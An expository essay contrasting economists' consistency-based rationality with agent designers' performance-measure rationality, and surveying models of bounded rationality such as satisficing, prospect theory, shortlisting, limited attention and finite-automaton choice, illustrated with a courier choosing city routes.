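# Bounded rationality in economics and in the design of autonomous agents: two formal meanings compared

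## What do economists and agent designers each mean by "rational"?

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents decide when they are less than perfectly rational, whether because they lack information, time or computing power or because someone designed them that way. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a shopper, a firm, a robot or a trading program. The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s to correct the economics of the day, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have since used it for their own purposes.

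A theory of bounded rationality needs an account of full rationality, and the two fields define it differently. Economists mostly call an agent rational when its choices are consistent with one another, a property known as economic rationality. People who design autonomous agents, meaning robots and software that act without a human directing each step, call an agent rational when it does as well as possible by some measure of success, given what it knows. This property is known as instrumental rationality. The two coincide often enough to be easily confused, but an agent can be fully economically rational and entirely lack instrumental rationality.

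### Economic rationality: choices that fit one ranking

Suppose a courier crosses a city each morning by the bridge, the tunnel or the ring road, and on some days one or two of these routes are shut. The set of options available in one choice is called a menu. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) defines a choice function as a rule that assigns to every possible menu the single option the individual picks from it. Three routes make seven menus (all three routes, three pairs and three single routes), and the courier's choice function gives the route she would take from each.

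That list is consistent if, whenever the courier chooses an option from a menu, she still chooses it after other options are removed. If she takes the bridge when all three routes are open, she should still take it when the tunnel is shut, because losing an option she was not going to use gives her no reason to change her mind.

This sounds like a weak demand, but it is enough to force all her choices into a single ranking, provided that there are finitely many options, that she picks exactly one from each menu, and that the choice function covers every menu. The argument is short:

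1. Offer the agent everything, and write down what it picks. Call this x₁.
2. Take x₁ away, offer the rest, and call the new pick x₂. Carry on until nothing remains. The result is a list x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.
3. Now take any menu A whatsoever, and let xₖ be the member of A that comes earliest in the list. Everything in A then lies within the set {xₖ, …, xₙ}, and that is exactly the set from which the agent picked xₖ in step 2.
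4. The agent picked xₖ from the larger set, and A is a smaller set that contains xₖ. By consistency, the agent picks xₖ from A.

So the agent always takes the highest-ranked option on offer. If we number the list from the bottom up, starting at 1, the agent behaves as if it were maximising that number, which economists call its utility. Conversely, any agent that always takes the highest-ranked available option from a fixed list is consistent, since removing lower-ranked options cannot change which one is highest.

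The "as if" in this result means that the utility numbers describe a pattern in the agent's choices and need not correspond to anything that goes on inside the agent. Gintis (2005), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory*, states a version of the theorem and notes that the same model also explains animal behaviour well, although nobody supposes that fruit flies and spiders do much thinking.

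The theorem also depends on which menus the observer sees. Suppose the observer sees the courier choose only from pairs, and she picks the bridge rather than the tunnel, the tunnel rather than the ring road, and the ring road rather than the bridge. No pair contains another pair, so these choices do not violate the consistency condition, but no ranking fits them. The violation appears only when she chooses from all three routes, because whichever route she picks, she rejected it in one of the pairs.

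If the courier may declare several routes equally acceptable, the choice function returns a set. The contraction form of consistency, which requires that a route she accepts from a large menu also be accepted from any smaller menu that includes it, is then too weak to guarantee that a preference relation underlies her choices. As Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) explain in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, the economist Amartya Sen showed that an expansion condition is also needed, under which an option acceptable on each of two menus must remain acceptable when the menus are merged. A courier who would take either route in every pair, but accepts only the tunnel when all three routes are open, satisfies the contraction condition but not the expansion condition.

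People may not always meet this condition. Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, summarise a study by Doyle and colleagues in a grocery store that sold two brands of baked beans in cans of the same size. The cheaper brand had only 19% of sales. Then a smaller can of the cheaper brand went on the shelf at the same price as its large can. Hardly anybody bought the small can, but the share of the cheaper brand's large can rose to 33%. If every shopper were consistent, anyone who chose that large can from the three options would also have chosen it from the original two, so the new can could only have taken buyers away from the old ones. Either some shoppers broke the condition, or they learned something about the value of the large can by seeing the small one next to it.

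The second possibility is often used to explain away apparent inconsistency. In *Homo Socialis*, Gintis and Helbing (2015) imagine a diner who prefers fish to steak in a restaurant that also serves lobster, because the fish there is probably fresh, but prefers steak to fish where there is no lobster. Her preferences seem inconsistent, but Gintis and Helbing make them consistent by treating "very fresh fish" and "fish of unknown freshness" as different dishes. That seems right for the diner, but this kind of relabeling needs a limit. If a theorist may relabel the options whenever the menu changes, no option appears on two menus, and no pattern of choice could count as inconsistent.

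### What the expected utility axioms add

The ranking result covers options whose outcomes are certain. For risky choices, economists rely on axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The objects of choice are now prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a known probability for each, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* sets out one version with three axioms:

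- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it likes P at least as much as Q and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R (transitivity).
- The Archimedean axiom: if Q lies between P and R in the agent's preferences, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to the agent as Q. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.
- Independence: if the agent likes P at least as much as Q, it still does after someone mixes the same third prospect into both, in the same proportion.

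An agent whose preferences satisfy all three behaves as if it gave each outcome x a utility u(x) and ranked prospects by the probability-weighted average,

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In the ranking theorem, the numbers 3, 2, 1 record only an order, so 300, 2, 1 would work equally well. Under risk, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. Suppose the courier most prefers to arrive at 9:00, then at 9:10, then at 9:40. We give 9:00 a utility of 1 and 9:40 a utility of 0. By the Archimedean axiom, there is some probability of 9:00 at which she finds a gamble between 9:00 and 9:40 exactly as good as a sure arrival at 9:10. If she needs an 80% chance of 9:00 before she will gamble, then 9:10 has a utility of 0.8 for her. For a colleague with the same ranking who needs only a 50% chance, it has a utility of 0.5, so the two will sometimes take different routes.

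In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage went further and showed how to infer an agent's probabilities, meaning its degrees of belief, from its choices among bets. Gintis and Helbing note that an agent who satisfies the axioms may still hold unreasonable beliefs and handle new evidence badly.

Economists and philosophers disagree about how many of these axioms rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle, since a sensible person may be unable to compare two options. Gintis and Helbing would keep completeness and add "prefer not to choose" as an option. Independence describes people's choices least accurately of the axioms, and several later theories of choice under risk, including prospect theory, drop it.

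### Instrumental rationality: doing well by a given measure

Agent designers start from the other end, with a job that somebody wants done. Here the courier is a robot. Its percepts are the things it observes, and its percept sequence is everything it has observed so far, in order. An agent function maps each percept sequence to an action. Brännström, Kampik and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Framework for Designing Boundedly Rational Agents*, define an expected utility function u(S, a), which gives a number for each action a in light of the percept sequence S. The agent function f is rational if it always returns an action with the highest number:

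f(S) ∈ argmaxₐ u(S, a).

It helps to split u into its two ingredients. One is the performance measure, the function by which the designer scores results. The other is the agent's knowledge, in the form of how likely each result is given what the agent has observed. Writing m(r) for the score of result r,

u(S, a) = Σᵣ P(r | S, a) · m(r).

Suppose the designer wants fast deliveries, so m is minus the number of minutes taken. The tunnel always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 if it is down and 40 if it is raised for a ship. From the harbour timetable, the robot estimates an 80% chance that the bridge is down. The expected time by bridge is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes, and the rational action is to take the bridge. If a ship then turns up and the delivery takes 40 minutes, the choice was still rational, because it is judged by what the robot knew when it chose. If a radio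 message lowers the chance to 50%, the expected time by bridge rises to 25 minutes and the robot should switch to the tunnel. Switching does not violate the consistency required by the economic definition, because Brännström and colleagues limit that definition to comparing choices between which the agent's knowledge has stayed the same.

The formula looks much like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern derived, which causes confusion. Their theorem derives the utility function from the agent's preferences, whatever those are, whereas someone other than the robot chooses its performance measure at the start. Kampik and Nieves treat the two as counterparts. They say that AI agents should maximise their performance measure (a definition they take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook) in the same way that an ideal economic agent acts on clear and consistent preferences. The comparison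 is natural, but it leaves out where the utilities and performance scores come from.

### Where the distinction comes from

Brännström and colleagues separate the two notions and credit the separation to a 2018 chapter by the economist Herbert Gintis. In 2005 Gintis called the word "rational" a misnomer, because it seems to imply giving reasons, staying unemotional or looking after oneself, when economic theory assumes only consistent preferences. Gintis and Helbing define "consistent" as complete, transitive and independent of irrelevant alternatives. The last requirement is the menu condition stated in terms of preferences, so an agent who prefers x to y on one menu does so on every menu that includes both. They add that such an agent need not be trying to maximise anything, and may make "foolish choices that thwart her larger objectives".

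In *Man, the Game Player*, a review of Gintis's book *Individuality and Entanglement*, Sauermann (2019) reports that Gintis abandons instrumental definitions of rationality and replaces them with consistency. Gintis therefore treats the two as competing definitions, and he mostly contrasts consistency with self-interest and good judgement. Brännström and colleagues draw the link between instrumental rationality and a performance measure from AI research.

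In practice, not all economists side with Gintis. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, identify two views within economics. On the first, rationality is just consistency of choice, and preferences are another way of writing down the choice function. On the second, people act on real beliefs and desires, and rationality means pursuing one's ends efficiently by the available means. They argue that economists praise the first view but work with the second, because explaining a market requires some account of what the people in it want. They also point out that an observer who knows only that someone has chosen consistently from past menus can infer nothing about what that person will choose from a new one.

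The second view is therefore already instrumental, but the ends are those of the person acting. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson describes a version closer to the agent designer's, in which rationality means maximising explicit rewards, typically money. An outsider can count money without asking what anyone wants, just as a designer can measure how long a robot takes to do a task.

### A perfectly consistent agent that always fails

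Suppose a programmer's sign error makes the courier robot choose the slowest available route. The bridge takes 10 minutes, the tunnel 20 and the ring road 35. When all three are open, the robot takes the ring road. If the ring road is shut, it takes the tunnel, and it uses the bridge only when nothing else is open.

This robot is rational by the economist's definition. It has a ranking (ring road, tunnel, bridge) and takes the highest-ranked option on every menu. It is also rational under risk if it always picks the action with the longest expected time, because it then maximises the expected value of a utility function, the number of minutes taken, and so satisfies all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It is the worst possible courier by the designer's measure. Testing for consistency would not reveal the fault, because the fault lies in what the robot ranks highly, and a consistent robot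 can have any ranking.

Gintis describes an experiment that provides a less extreme, human example. The economists James Andreoni and John Miller gave each subject a sum of money to divide with a second person. They varied the sum and the price of giving, so that a dollar for the other person might cost the subject more or less than a dollar. About 75% of the subjects gave something away, and 98% passed a standard test of consistency for choices under a budget, as shoppers are supposed to. But if the subjects were scored by the money they took home, most would score lower because they gave some away.

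Conversely, an agent that maximises a fixed performance measure with fixed knowledge will generally be consistent, because the measure ranks its options. Ties are one exception. If two routes take equally long, the robot loses nothing by taking one when three routes are open and the other when only those two are, though this strictly breaks the condition. Another exception arises when the available options carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites work by the biologist John McNamara and colleagues on foraging animals. The food options in front of an animal can indicate what will be available soon, so an animal that gets as much food as possible may choose intransitively over time. Whether this is a real inconsistency depends, as with the fish and the lobster, on how finely the observer describes the options.

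### Simon's proposal

Neither definition so far puts any limit on the agent. The courier compares all the routes, and the robot finds the maximum, however long that takes. Economists call the human version of this ideal economic man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as someone who has complete information about the options, foresees every consequence, and can solve whatever optimisation problem results. In 1955 Simon proposed to replace him with an agent whose rationality fits the information it can get and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms", in the kinds of environment where those organisms live. One of Simon's models was satisficing, in which the agent stops searching once it finds a good enough option.

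With the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in the late 1930s, economists turned from how people reason to what they choose. Simon objected to this as well as to economists' unrealistic assumptions, because he thought it left out what needed explaining. He later made the point by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals, given the constraints it faces, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, two robots might both take the bridge on a morning when it is the best route, one because it worked through the harbour timetable and the other because it always takes whichever road is on its left. Their choices are equally substantively rational, but only the first robot used a sound procedure, and only the first is likely to do well the next day.

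Economic and instrumental rationality are both substantive in Simon's sense. Each is a standard for what an agent does, so the agent can meet it by any internal process, including luck.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

Once limits enter, the word "bounded" turns out to cover three different situations.

In the simplest case, the agent has fixed resources. For example, a robot with one small processor may have to decide before the traffic light changes. It can't finish some calculations in time, so it makes sense for the designer to ask which of the programs that can run on this machine would score best. An agent that runs that program has what AI researchers call bounded optimality.

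In other cases the agent has no fixed limit on computation, but every minute the robot spends planning delays the parcel by a minute. Savage saw that the cost of computation was a problem for his own theory. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, he imagines a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to work out the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

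The remaining sense comes from engineering. Brännström and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational when someone has "deliberately and systematically relaxed" its rationality. Their examples include robots that plan around people, which may pass over the shortest route for one that better fits what the people nearby are doing. Such a robot could compute the shortest route, and may well have done so, but its designer wants it to act otherwise, so the relaxation has little to do with scarcity.

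One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what a faster processor would change. It would loosen the fixed limit and reduce the time that thinking takes, but it would not change the deliberate relaxation. Simon's organisms, with their limited information and computing power, belong with the first two cases. Much of the engineering work that Brännström and colleagues survey belongs with the third, although it uses Simon's term.

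### Describing, judging and advising

Theories of rationality also differ in purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes three kinds of theory: descriptive theories, which explain or predict what people decide; normative theories, which specify the standard for evaluating a decision; and prescriptive theories, which recommend what a particular agent ought to do. In its example, the axioms of arithmetic are the normative standard for both children and adults. A psychologist's account of how people add, including their mistakes, is descriptive. A school curriculum is prescriptive, and differs for children and adults because a prescriptive theory combines a fixed standard with facts about what the learner can do.

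The same division applies to choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory to fit how people respond to gains and losses, so it is descriptive. The expected utility axioms can serve as a normative standard. A design for a robot with a small processor is prescriptive, since it needs both a performance measure and facts about the machine. A prescriptive theory may therefore recommend a choice that looks like a mistake by the normative standard alone, such as settling for the tunnel without checking the timetable.

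Economists have not always kept these purposes apart. Blume and Easley complain that many textbooks justify transitivity with the money pump argument and then move straight to a theory of what consumers actually buy. In that argument, someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a would pay a little to swap b for a, then a for c, then c for b, and would end up with the original item and less money. This is a reason to avoid such preferences, but it isn't evidence that people do avoid them. Blume and Easley are more sympathetic to a related argument about financial markets, which is that traders with incoherent beliefs will lose their money or will be too few to move prices much. That is a factual claim, so market data can count against it.

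## How do economists model bounded rationality?

Most economic models of bounded rationality start with a perfectly rational decision-maker and remove one of its idealized traits. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) lists four such traits: full information, unlimited powers of calculation, a complete ranking of the options, and indifference to how the options are described. Real people fall short on all four, and economists have modeled each shortfall.

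### Satisficing

Simon started with the calculations that perfect play would require in chess. A player could in principle play perfectly by using the minimax method, working out every line of play to the end of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats Simon's point that this would involve more positions than there are molecules in the universe. People still play chess quite well, and Simon thought they do it by satisficing, looking for a good move instead of the best one.

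A satisficer needs an order in which to look at the options and an aspiration level, which is the lowest value she will accept. Suppose the options come in the order a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, option aᵢ is worth u(aᵢ) to her, and her aspiration level is t. She takes the first aᵢ for which

u(aᵢ) ≥ t

and never looks at the rest. If no option is good enough she takes the last one, at least in the version that Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, uses. In the economist Reinhard Selten's version, she has several goals that she cannot combine into one score, and she raises or lowers the aspiration level for each goal depending on what is feasible.

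Suppose the courier can cross the city in 10 minutes by the bridge, 20 by the tunnel or 35 by the ring road, and will accept any route that takes 25 or less. She takes whichever of the bridge and tunnel her phone lists first, so if the tunnel comes first, she never finds out that the bridge was faster. Travel agents seem to have behaved similarly. An internal American Airlines study from 1981, cited by Salant, found that agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time, and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. American owned the booking system, so it had a reason to move its own flights up the list. Smaller airlines accused it of doing so, and the US government began to regulate the display.

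A satisficer's choices can still look perfectly consistent to an observer. If the phone always lists the tunnel, then the bridge, then the ring road, the courier takes the tunnel whenever it is open, the bridge when the tunnel is shut, and the ring road when both are shut. These choices fit a single ranking, so she is economically rational, although she wastes ten minutes every time both the tunnel and the bridge are open. The choices of any satisficer with a fixed search order and a fixed aspiration level also fit a ranking, with the acceptable options first, in the order she meets them, followed by the unacceptable ones in reverse order. The inconsistency appears only when the search order changes, and a choice function defined only on menus does not record that order.

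### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory doesn't spare the agent any calculation. It changes the values and probabilities that go into the calculation, so that the way someone frames a choice can affect it. The agent measures each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as her current wealth or the result she was hoping for. For a gamble that brings a gain x with probability p and a loss y otherwise, she computes

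V = w⁺(p) · v(x) + w⁻(1 − p) · v(y).

The value function v, with the figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent is below 1, so each extra euro of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient is λ, and when it is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ replace the stated probabilities with decision weights. People tend to overweight probabilities below about a third and underweight those above it, and they react strongly to changes near certainty. For example, in a hypothetical game of Russian roulette, they would pay more to go from one bullet to none than from four bullets to three.

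Changing the reference point can change the courier's choice even when the routes and their odds stay the same. Suppose she faces the robot's earlier choice between the tunnel, which always takes 20 minutes, and the bridge, which has an 80% chance of taking 10 minutes and otherwise takes 40. Kahneman and Tversky studied money, but we can apply their value function to minutes and leave out the decision weights for now. If she has promised the customer 20 minutes, the tunnel is worth 0 to her, while the bridge offers an 80% chance of gaining 10 minutes and a 20% chance of losing 20. With λ at 2.25, the bridge is worth 0.8 × 7.6 − 0.2 × 31.4, or about −0.2, so she narrowly prefers the tunnel. If she has promised 40 minutes, neither route can bring a loss. The tunnel is then worth 14.0 and the bridge 16.0, so she takes the bridge.

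The value of 2.25 for λ comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. According to Brown, Imai and colleagues in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), it was the median for 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. Economists went on using it for decades, for instance in simulations of financial markets. Brown and colleagues collected 607 later estimates from 150 papers, with a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69. About 94% of the estimates are above 1. In the published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), a statistical model of the same estimates gives a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

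The difference in λ is large enough to change people's choices. Suppose a person is offered an even chance of losing €100 or winning a larger sum, and she weights the two probabilities equally. She will play only if the possible win is at least about €251 when λ is 2.25, €216 when it is 1.97, and €182 when it is 1.69. The courier who promised 20 minutes switches to the bridge if λ is 1.97, but she switches back to the tunnel if she also weights the 80% chance as if it were 70% and the 20% chance as if it were 25%.

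Evidence also suggests that loss aversion depends on the setting. Brown and colleagues describe a smaller meta-analysis, by Walasek and others, that re-estimated one version of the model from the raw data of published lottery experiments and found an average loss-aversion coefficient of only 1.31. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites experiments in which people showed no loss aversion when the stakes were small or when they made the same choice repeatedly, and evidence that people stop misjudging probabilities once they learn them by sampling instead of reading them.

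In Kahneman and Tversky's original version of prospect theory, shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one could make a gamble less attractive. Their 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, fixed this by weighting each outcome's probability according to its rank among the outcomes.

### Four choices that no ranking fits

Prospect theory deals with risk, but people can also be inconsistent about options with no risk attached. Call the bridge x, the tunnel y and the ring road z, and suppose the courier makes these choices:

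- x from {x, y}
- y from {y, z}
- z from {x, z}
- x from {x, y, z}

The choices from pairs form the same cycle as before. No single ranking fits them, because it would have to put x above y, y above z and z above x. Together with her choice from the full menu, they also violate the consistency condition, because she stops choosing the bridge when the tunnel is closed.

Experiments have found cycles like this. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, cite a study by Loomes and colleagues in which 64% of subjects produced at least one cycle among three options. They also cite an experiment in which gray jays chose between raisins at the ends of tubes. All the birds preferred one raisin at 28 cm to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred one at 28 cm to three at 56 cm.

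Some psychologists doubt that such results show inconsistent preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they object that experimenters collect choices one after another, so a person may have changed her mind between two choices without contradicting herself. Nor does everyone choose in cycles. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) find that most of the people they study make choices that fit a single ranking.

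### Shortlisting

Manzini and Mariotti explain the cycle by giving the chooser two criteria, which she applies in a fixed order. They call this the rational shortlist method, and they published it in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007). Let P₁ and P₂ be two relations, each of which says that some options beat others, and write max(S; P) for the members of S that nothing else in S beats under P. The choice from menu S is then

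c(S) = max(max(S; P₁); P₂).

The decision maker uses one relation, P₁, to make a shortlist and a second, P₂, to choose from it. Each relation has to be asymmetric, meaning that two options can't both beat each other, but it doesn't have to compare every pair. If P₁ always leaves exactly one option, the method reduces to ordinary rational choice.

Manzini and Mariotti illustrate the same four choices with a driver who looks at traffic first and length second. Suppose the courier also looks at traffic first, but looks at the toll second. The usual queue is 4 minutes at the tunnel, 7 at the bridge and 10 on the ring road, and she ignores differences of less than 5 minutes. The tunnel therefore beats the ring road on traffic, and no other pair differs enough to count. The ring road is free, the bridge costs €2 and the tunnel costs €5.

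| Open routes | Left after comparing queues | Cheapest of these |
|---|---|---|
| bridge, tunnel | bridge, tunnel | bridge |
| tunnel, ring road | tunnel | tunnel |
| bridge, ring road | bridge, ring road | ring road |
| all three | bridge, tunnel | bridge |

The last column reproduces her choices. When all three routes are open, the tunnel eliminates the ring road, and she then chooses the bridge because it is cheaper than the tunnel. When the tunnel is shut, nothing eliminates the ring road, and she chooses it because it is free.

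The 5-minute threshold is Tversky's idea, which Manzini and Mariotti (2009) develop in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*. They point out that hardly anyone who puts price first would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars on a house. A chooser who ignores small differences can let later criteria decide such cases. On a finite set of options, a sequence of criteria with thresholds can explain exactly the same choices as a sequence of arbitrary relations without cycles.

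Shortlisting rules out some behaviour. Suppose the courier takes the tunnel whenever it is one of two open routes, but takes the bridge when all three are open. Neither of the other routes can beat the tunnel on traffic, because she would then choose that route over the tunnel when only those two were open. So the tunnel always survives the first stage, and by the same reasoning it survives the second. Shortlisting therefore can't explain why she takes the bridge when all three routes are open, even with more than two criteria.

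Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function is a rational shortlist method if and only if it meets two conditions. The first is again the expansion condition, under which an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when they are merged. The second limits how the menu can influence choice. In their example, a diner picks steak over fish when those are the only dishes, and also when the menu adds a long list of pizzas. The condition then rules out her picking fish when the menu has steak, fish and only a few of the pizzas.

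### Limited attention

The other explanation is that the courier has one ranking but does not notice every route. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) write Γ(S) for the options on menu S that the courier considers. She picks the best of those according to her fixed ranking.

Without some restriction on Γ, this would explain anything, since an economist could always say that she noticed only the option she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore require Γ to be an attention filter:

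if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x).

If a decision maker does not notice an option, removing it does not change what she notices. This seems reasonable for someone who doesn't know that she is overlooking anything. It also holds for many shortcuts, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers or only the first page of search results. It holds too for a person who decides in advance which options are worth inspecting, because if another option were worth adding after the removal, she could have added it before.

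Suppose the courier likes the ring road best, then the bridge, then the tunnel. She thinks of the ring road only when the tunnel is shut, because the city then puts up diversion signs to it. If all three routes are open, she considers the bridge and the tunnel and takes the bridge. If only the tunnel and the ring road are open, she considers only the tunnel and takes it. If the tunnel is shut, she takes the ring road. This fits all four choices, and Γ is an attention filter, because removing the ring road while the tunnel is open doesn't change which routes she considers.

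In both explanations, the courier excludes the ring road whenever the tunnel is open and uses the same ranking to choose among the remaining routes. The explanations differ in whether she rejected the ring road because of its traffic or didn't notice it. Permanent signs would change her behaviour only if she hadn't noticed it.

Limited attention can also explain the baked beans example, in which adding a small can of the cheaper brand increased sales of its large can. A shopper might prefer the cheaper brand's large can to its rival all along, but notice it only when the small can is next to it. The shopper's choices then fit a single preference ranking, and the shopper learns nothing new about quality.

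This flexibility makes limited attention hard to refute when there are few options. With three options there are 24 possible choice functions, since the agent can pick any of three from the full menu and either of two from each of the three pairs. Six of the 24 fit a single ranking. Shortlisting accounts for those six and for the six in which the choices from pairs form a cycle, 12 in total. Limited attention accounts for all 24. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) states more generally that the model is difficult to test on small sets of options and that many other models of choice are special cases of it.

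An economist needs at least four options and a rule for inferring preferences to get evidence against the model. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer that someone prefers x to y if she chooses x from a menu but chooses something else when y is removed. She must have noticed y, because removing an unnoticed option changes nothing, so she chose x over an option she had considered. The model fits her choices exactly when the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

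### Judging what is good for the chooser

Economists use these models partly to explain choices and partly to judge which option would leave a person better off. The second task seems easy when a person's choices are consistent, because an economist can treat the ranking that fits them as the person's own view of what is good for her. The courier's choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them all, and the economist has to decide which ones to trust.

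The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge which options are better for the courier without any theory of how she chooses. If she sometimes picks one option while another is available, and never picks the other while the first is available, they count the first as better for her. Their criterion ranks the bridge above the tunnel and the tunnel above the ring road. It doesn't rank the bridge against the ring road, because she has chosen each over the other. But if the story about the diversion signs is true, the ring road is her favourite, and she failed to take it while the tunnel was open only because she didn't notice it.

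The rule of Masatlioglu and colleagues leads to a more cautious conclusion. She switches from the bridge to the ring road when the tunnel closes, which shows only that she prefers the bridge to the tunnel. They also construct a case in which the two methods contradict each other. A customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, where the manager never puts products x and y together and gives y priority whenever it is in stock. She therefore never buys x while y is available, so y is better for her by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. But when y sells out, she switches from z to x, which shows by Masatlioglu and colleagues' rule that she preferred z to y. When z sells out too, she switches from x to a fourth product, so she also preferred x to z, and therefore prefers x to y. Bernheim and Rangel accept that an economist who knows which products the customer thinks are on offer should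 take this into account.

The verdict still depends on the theory of attention. In a related model, which Akgün and Gerasimou call "overwhelming choice", people overlook options because the menu is crowded, so if they notice an option on a large menu, they also notice it on any smaller menu containing it. The courier's choices fit this model if she likes the tunnel best, then the ring road, then the bridge, but thinks only of the bridge whenever it and the tunnel are both open. In that case the tunnel is better for her than the bridge, the opposite of the only conclusion the attention filter allowed. If she is instead shortlisting, she has already considered and rejected the ring road, and a planner who sent her there to save the toll would be overruling her dislike of queues.

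Firms face a similar problem. A product may sell badly because customers dislike it or because they have never noticed it, and improving the product will not help much in the second case.

### Choosing with a small memory

Rubinstein, Abraham Neyman and others used finite automata to study repeated games. A finite automaton is an imaginary machine whose only memory is a limited number of internal states. A player who cooperates until the other side cheats, and then never cooperates again, needs two states, one for before the cheating and one for after.

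Salant applies the same idea to choosing from a list. The automaton reads the options one at a time. In state q, on reading option x, it either moves to a new state g(q, x) or stops. When it stops, or when the list runs out, it chooses f(q, x), which must be on the list. Salant measures a choice rule's complexity by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to follow it.

Satisficing needs just one state, because the automaton only has to remember that it hasn't stopped yet. Every rule that a one-state automaton can follow is a form of satisficing. Picking the best of n options by a fixed ranking takes n − 1 states. If the courier ranks the bridge first, the tunnel second and the ring road last, she can stop as soon as she hears that the bridge is open. Until then, she only has to remember whether she has heard about the tunnel, so she needs two states for three routes.

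Her cyclical choices take more memory. For the order of the list not to matter, she has to distinguish five situations: she has heard of no route, only the bridge, only the ring road, only the bridge and the ring road, or the tunnel but not the bridge. Once she has heard of both the bridge and the tunnel, she can stop and take the bridge. Salant proves that any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the list and doesn't fit a ranking needs more states than a ranking does, and that any rule that needs fewer states than a ranking depends on the order. So a shortage of this kind of memory can't explain the courier's cycle, although it may well explain why travel agents preferred the first flight on the screen.

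Salant then assumes that the list is random and looks for the rule with the highest expected utility among those that use K states. With one state, the best rule is to satisfice, with an aspiration level equal to the expected value of reading on. For example, suppose flights come in four equally common grades, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each flight has a 10% chance of being the last on the list. Reading on is then worth about 3.5 on average, so the automaton should hold out for a 4. If each flight has a 50% chance of being the last, reading on is worth only about 2.8, and the automaton should accept a 3 or a 4.

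With more states, the automaton can remember K − 1 particular options, and it raises its aspiration level when it meets one of them. The best such rule still favours options near the start of the list, and sometimes the last one. Adding an option can lead to a worse choice, for instance because the new option is just good enough to stop the search early. Psychologists usually describe such patterns as biases, but in this model they result from the best rule available to a chooser with little memory. Salant notes that the number of states doesn't measure other demands on the chooser, such as the effort of finding the next option.

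### The dispute over "as if" models

Salant's agent satisfices because somebody has solved an optimisation problem for it. Many economists are willing to model all bounded rationality this way. They rely on Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that economists may describe people as if they maximised utility, whatever goes on in their heads. Rubinstein gives the example of a shopper who always spends a fixed share α of her income on one good and the rest on another. She follows a rule of thumb, but she buys exactly what she would if she were maximising x₁^α · x₂^(1−α), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. An economist who uses that formula will correctly predict what she buys when a price goes up.

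Economists can also model an agent's limits within utility maximisation. Those who follow George Stigler's 1961 work add the cost of gathering information, so the agent maximises utility under more constraints. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* applies the theory of rational inattention to derive even the set of options that someone considers from such a calculation. In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) represent Simon's aspiration level by a utility function that is close to 1 above a threshold and close to 0 below it. If the function is exactly 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, an agent that maximises expected utility picks the gamble most likely to clear the threshold.

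Simon's objection to revealed preference applies here too. To know whether an option is good enough, a person has to search, combine what she finds and decide when to stop. Simon wanted a theory of how people do those things. Saying that chess players behave as if they had solved the game under constraints doesn't explain how they play so well without solving it.

People may also be unable to behave as if they were optimising in every case. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method always finds the best action given a signal, unless one action is best whatever the signal means. People could still optimise in familiar, easy cases, which may be enough for a lot of economics.

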